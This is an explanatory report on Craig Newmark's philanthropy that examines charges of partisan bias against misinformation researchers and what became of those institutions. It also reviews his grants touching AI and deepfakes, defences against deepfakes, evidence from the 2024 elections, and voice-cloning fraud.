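Conservative critics argue that the field works against them. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made this case in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As pro-democracy philanthropy grows, experts warn of many obstacles to combating misinformation*. He said donors who fight misinformation are reacting to the growth of alternative right-wing media, which progressives distrust, rather than trying to sort out the truth. In the same article Julie Pace, executive editor of the Associated Press, said of her own organisation that "we don't have a partisan agenda", but that does not address Schambra's point about donors.

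Some facts support his suspicion. All 21 of the most prominent repeat spreaders that the Election Integrity Partnership identified on Twitter were on the right. The researchers reply that in 2020 the losing candidate and his allies were the ones claiming fraud, so an even-handed search would still find mostly right-wing accounts. That is a good answer for 2020, though it would be more convincing after an election in which the left had made similar claims. In 2022, Stanford and Graphika also exposed a network of fake accounts that promoted pro-American messages abroad.

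Republicans in Congress took the charge further in November 2023, when the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report accusing the partnership of helping federal officials censor Americans. The report cited a 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council employee said the partnership was set up at the request of CISA, the federal agency that helps states secure elections. It also listed people and outlets whose posts the partnership had flagged, among them Trump, the broadcaster Sean Hannity and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Stanford and the University of Washington replied that the partnership was their own project, that it had no power to remove anything and that platforms made their own decisions. Platforms took no action on 65% of the links the partnership reported, which supports the claim that they decided for themselves.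 Critics also complained that some tickets were poor judgements, and the flagging of satire supports that complaint.

The courts never decided whether the contacts amounted to censorship. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022 over its dealings with social media companies. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from working with the partnership or the Stanford observatory to get lawful posts removed. An appeals court struck out that part of the order two months later. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the rest of the order by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts. The ruling helped the researchers, but America First Legal, a conservative group,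 had also sued some of them directly, and that case was still open when the Supreme Court ruled.

The Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation, faces a more specific accusation. It sells risk ratings of news sites to advertising companies, which can use them to withhold adverts, so a poor rating can cost a publisher money. In December 2022 the Index published a study of the US market. The ten sites it rated riskiest included the New York Post, The Daily Wire and the libertarian magazine Reason, and almost all the others were conservative. The ten it rated safest included NPR, The New York Times and HuffPost, but also The Wall Street Journal.

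The Index answered that its reviewers read articles without knowing the source, and that a high-risk rating does not mean a site publishes falsehoods. But Reason lost marks partly because the reviewers found no published policies on matters such as fact-checking and corrections. This is a flaw in the ratings, because an advertiser who sees the name "Disinformation Index" is unlikely to realise that a magazine can score badly for not publishing such policies. The bias charge is stronger against the Index than against the election researchers, because the Index judged whole outlets by debatable criteria and its ratings could cut their income. The Craig Newmark Foundation made its $250,000 grant to the Index's US arm the year before that study came out, and nothing connects the grant to the study.

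### What became of the institutions

Stamos stepped down as director of the Stanford observatory in 2023, and Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager, in 2024. That June the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. The university disputed that description and denied giving in to outside pressure, but acknowledged that the founding grants would soon run out. It kept the child safety work under a new leader and ended rapid research on elections. By then Stanford had also spent heavily on lawyers. Newmark had given $5 million to build the team, which worked through two national elections, but Stanford did not find enough money to replace his grant.

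The Washington centre has lasted better, publishing rapid research on the 2024 election without Stanford and continuing to operate in 2025. It also had other donors. Hewlett Foundation's *University of Washington* (2024) records $225,000 for its research on digital disinformation, awarded in August 2024 for 24 months. That grant's term has now ended, and public money has become harder to find. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of such research, cancelled grants for the study of misinformation.

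The Global Disinformation Index lost support soon after its US ratings appeared. The National Endowment for Democracy, which is largely government-funded, stopped funding it in February 2023, and Microsoft's advertising business suspended its use of the ratings. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Clare Melford, the Index's co-founder, from entering the country and accused her and four other Europeans of promoting censorship. The Index called the ban an attack on free speech.

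Donovan moved to Boston University as an assistant professor in September 2023. Harvard kept the rights to the work she had done there as a staff member, and its general counsel promised that the project's published materials would stay available in an archive.

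## Grants touching deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The Craig Newmark Foundation has not labelled any grant on its lists as being for work on deepfakes, but it labels almost every grant "general purpose", so the missing label is weak evidence on its own. The clearest sign of such funding is the $500,000 it gave to two groups with AI in their names in 2022 and 2023, about 0.6% of what it paid out in those years. Common Sense Media, which advocates for children on media and technology, received much more, but AI was only part of the work Newmark was supporting.

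The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Craig Newmark Foundation's returns, and those for 2023 from Granted AI.

| Recipient | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the People | – | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | – | $50,000 | – |
| Common Sense Media | $2,500,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

### What the recipients did about false content

AI for the People, a nonprofit in Brooklyn, has the closest connection to disinformation. According to Salzburg Global's *Mutale Nkonde*, its founder campaigns against algorithmic bias, in which software treats some groups unfairly, and the group has advised the Biden White House. Newmark was its second-largest funder, after the MacArthur Foundation, and supplied almost a fifth of the $2.4 million in grants it received from 2020 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc*. In 2021 the Ford Foundation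 gave it $300,000 for research and practical work against disinformation aimed at Black communities and other communities of colour. That grant ran until March 2023, so the group was probably still doing this work when Newmark first paid it.

One of Nkonde's disinformation studies had already ended badly. In *Disinformation creep*, published in January 2021, Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues accused American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS) of discouraging Black Americans from voting for the Democratic Party. ADOS is a movement that campaigns for reparations for Black Americans whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States. They collected 534,000 tweets and used a second set of 1.36 million to count daily activity. They argued that ADOS mixed real grievances with slight distortions of the news. They also thought its near-silence on Covid-19 undermined its claim to represent Black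 Americans' interests.

ADOS challenged the findings, and the journal commissioned two reviews. The external reviewer found that the conclusions rested mainly on the researchers' reading of a few selected tweets, according to HKS Misinformation Review's *Retraction note* (2021). The team had written in the methods section that it chose tweets that "best illustrated the point we wanted to make", which should have been a warning. A partial replication did not support the claim that ADOS lacked concern about Covid-19. Nkonde and her colleagues conceded several of the defects. The journal retracted the paper in December 2021 and admitted that its editorial process had also failed.

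The paper also used the word "disinformation" too broadly. Yvette Carnell, who co-founded ADOS, had told CNN that her supporters should vote for Democrats in lower races but withhold their presidential vote until the party offered a reparations plan. Even if that is a terrible strategy, it is an open political bargain and doesn't depend on anyone believing something false. Five of the ten researchers drew salaries from MoveOn, a progressive group that supported the Democratic presidential campaign, and the analysis was part of a project that also ran a counter-campaign aimed at Black voters. The paper disclosed these ties, but they give some support to critics who say the field favours one party.

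There is no sign that Newmark paid for the study. The paper was retracted before his first known grant to AI for the People, and its funding statement does not name him. But he started funding the group within about a year of the public retraction and has given no public reason for choosing it. The study also looked at tweets written by people, so even this work was not about AI-generated misinformation.

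The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) works less directly on deepfakes and misinformation. It assesses governments' AI policies, trains policy specialists and publishes a yearly index of AI and democratic values. *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists Craig Newmark Philanthropies among CAIDP's donors but does not list combating false content among CAIDP's goals. CAIDP supports the EU's AI Act, but the duty to disclose deepfakes is one provision of that very broad law.

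Newmark gave Common Sense Media $14 million over about a decade for work on cybersecurity and AI safety, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The AI share must be a good deal smaller. The foundation paid $4.5 million of the total in 2021 and 2022, before the group announced in 2023 that it would rate AI products. Common Sense Media (2023) said that his money would contribute to those ratings, which cover matters such as a product's suitability for children, and to an AI literacy programme for schools. A further $2 million in Common Sense Media (2024) was for three projects:

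- reviews of AI products
- cybersecurity education for parents and teachers
- advocacy on data privacy and the accountability of social media companies

Common Sense Media did not mention deepfakes or misinformation in either announcement. A good AI literacy lesson would probably cover both, so this is the most plausible case of Newmark's money being used against them. Newmark counted the 2024 grant as part of a $100 million initiative against cyberattacks.

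### AI and the 2024 election

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, does not include Newmark among the eight funders it thanks for its AI Elections Initiative. The initiative briefed leaders on deepfakes and other threats, with input from more than 100 specialists. It would have been a natural project for him to support, since the Aspen Institute was already one of his biggest grantees. *Why Craig Newmark Is Concerned — and Hopeful — for American Democracy*, a March 2024 interview in Inside Philanthropy, also listed AI among his interests and described reliable information for voters as one of his main answers to threats against democracy.

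The foundation gave the Brennan Center $300,000 in 2023, in addition to a grant in 2022. Both were general-purpose grants, so neither can count as support for work on AI. The 2024 grant list is even less useful for identifying AI grants, because most of that year's money went into a donor-advised fund.

Other foundations make the purpose of their grants easier to find. The Packard Foundation, for example, lists $450,000 for the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy to counter the dangers that "disinformation, social media, and AI pose to voters and elections". Newmark gave AI for the People the same amount in total, but nobody outside the two organisations can say what the money was for.

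### Three defences against deepfakes

Funders' main options for addressing deepfakes are tools that detect them, systems that record where a file came from, and teaching the public about deepfakes.

A detector is usually a machine-learning model trained on many real and fake files. It learns small differences between them, such as patterns in the pixels or unnatural transitions in a voice, and estimates how likely a new file is to be fake. Its accuracy tends to fall when the file comes from a generator that was not in its training data, or when a platform has compressed the file and obscured those differences.

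When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine clips than fake ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 election clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine clips. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so only about 15% of the flagged clips will be fake. A newsroom can manage this if a person checks every flagged clip, but a platform that removes them automatically would take down far more real footage than fake.

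Provenance systems record a file's history rather than judge whether it is fake. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the file's contents, called a hash, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed the file without recording the change, the new hash won't match the signed one. The record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't carry it over and some platforms strip it from uploads. People making fakes also have no reason to attach one. A missing record therefore proves very little, at least until most genuine files have one. Even with a valid record, a real video of an old riot can mislead people if someone posts it as today's news.

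Teaching is the only one of the three that Newmark's AI grantees say his money supports. Lessons that tell people to look for strange hands or stiff faces go out of date as the generators improve. Habits that work even on convincing fakes are safer to teach, such as finding out who first posted a clip and whether anyone else recorded the same event. The prebunking results of Maertens and colleagues are encouraging, but they concern misinformation in general and may not carry over to deepfakes.

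Teaching people about deepfakes can also do harm if it makes them suspicious of everything. Someone who learns to call every awkward clip a fake is no better informed, and a politician caught on a real video can exploit that suspicion by claiming the recording is fake. Any test of a deepfake course therefore needs to include genuine clips and measure how often people reject them.

### How much deepfakes mattered

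The case for spending more to counter election deepfakes depends on whether they change elections, and the evidence from 2024 is mostly reassuring. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed what was known about generative AI in that year's elections around the world. They concluded that its predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. One reason they give is that mass persuasion is hard, whether a person or an AI writes the message.

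Shortly before the US vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) had similarly found that few deepfakes had the impact observers had feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than credible evidence. Newmark's foundation paid the council $3 million in 2023, according to Granted AI. The council raises money to track foreign influence campaigns, which gives it some incentive to exaggerate the threat, so its moderate assessment is somewhat more credible. It did find real uses of AI. Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation that the US Justice Department disrupted that September, promoted some of its websites with AI-generated advertisements, using AI to produce an old kind of propaganda more cheaply.

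These findings cover only the fakes that somebody noticed, and a cloned voice in a private call or message may leave no public trace. The findings also describe 2024, and the tools for making fakes have become much better since then.

Chatbots that argue with voters raise a separate issue, because they can influence people without faking anything. A chatbot can spend ten minutes answering a person's particular objections, while a deepfake usually gets a few seconds of attention from someone scrolling past. Researchers measure the chatbot's influence by randomly assigning people to discuss politics with an AI system or do something else, then comparing their views afterwards. If the first group's views shift more, that doesn't contradict Simon and Altay, because the experiment measures the effect on people who have the conversation, while an election study measures the effect on everyone,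 including the many who would never have one.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. If a chatbot changed the votes of 5% of the people who talked to it, and a campaign got 1% of the electorate to talk to it, it would change 0.05% of votes, or 500 in every million. Few election studies could detect that, although it could decide a very close race. The real effect might be even smaller, because opinions can drift back before election day and the other side can run a chatbot too. But the share of voters who talk to a chatbot is the number most likely to grow, as more people ask AI systems political questions on their own, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to how long this will stay a minor problem.

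On this evidence, Newmark's apparent neglect of election deepfakes was not an obvious mistake in 2024.

### The turn to fraud and security

There is a stronger case for worrying about fraud than about attempts to sway elections, because a scammer can succeed by deceiving one person, such as a parent frightened by a cloned voice. Michael Enos of TechSoup told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI is making attacks cheap enough for criminals to profit from smaller victims, including charities.

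Consumer Reports, which received $5 million from Newmark's foundation in 2022, has done the most relevant work on deepfakes of any grantee discussed here. In March 2025 it assessed voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its paper *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. A company could require the speaker to read out a new sentence, which would stop a scammer who has only an old recording. Preventing misuse in the product has an advantage over the other defences because the victim doesn't have to spot the fake, but a determined criminal can switch to a product with weaker rules.

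Consumer Reports then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to act against voice-cloning fraud, and more than 75,000 people supported the appeal. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites an FTC analysis showing that reports of older people losing $10,000 or more to scammers impersonating government agencies or businesses have more than quadrupled since 2020. That figure covers all kinds of impersonation, so it can't show how much of the rise is due to AI. There is also no evidence that Newmark's money paid for the voice-cloning test. Consumer Reports has described his support more broadly, as backing for its work on cybersecurity and threats from emerging technology.

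Newmark's own contribution is Take9, a campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds, with the slogan "Count Before You Click". Aspen Digital runs much of it. The news highlights on the Craig Newmark Philanthropies home page include a June 2026 video campaign with a Muppet. Pausing is sensible because scammers rely on haste, but nine seconds of listening won't expose a good voice clone. The pause helps only if people use it to check another way, for example by hanging up on a supposed relative and calling back on a number they already have.

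Newmark told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he would probably have to spend "some serious money" on the Take9 campaign. In the same interview, he said of his cybersecurity and scam-prevention grants as a whole that "there appear to be only indirect measures of effectiveness". Take9's effect, at least, could be measured directly. An employer could show the campaign to a random half of its staff, send everyone harmless imitation scam emails for a few months, and compare how many people in each half clicked. This would cost very little compared with a national advertising campaign.

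Newmark now also talks about AI largely in terms of security. At a Fortune conference in Detroit on 17 November 2026, he called AI safety and cybersecurity a matter of national security and said that "neither industry nor government is getting the job done". He was about to spend two days in Washington on the issue and was building "back-channel relationships with AI companies and others", according to Sydney Lake's *Craigslist founder Craig Newmark has given away $500M* (2026).

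At the same event he said "my prior efforts have all failed", referring to his attempts to influence politics in Washington, not his grants. He made an exception for his conversations with people who defend the country against foreign attacks, and said they had told him to keep his mouth shut.
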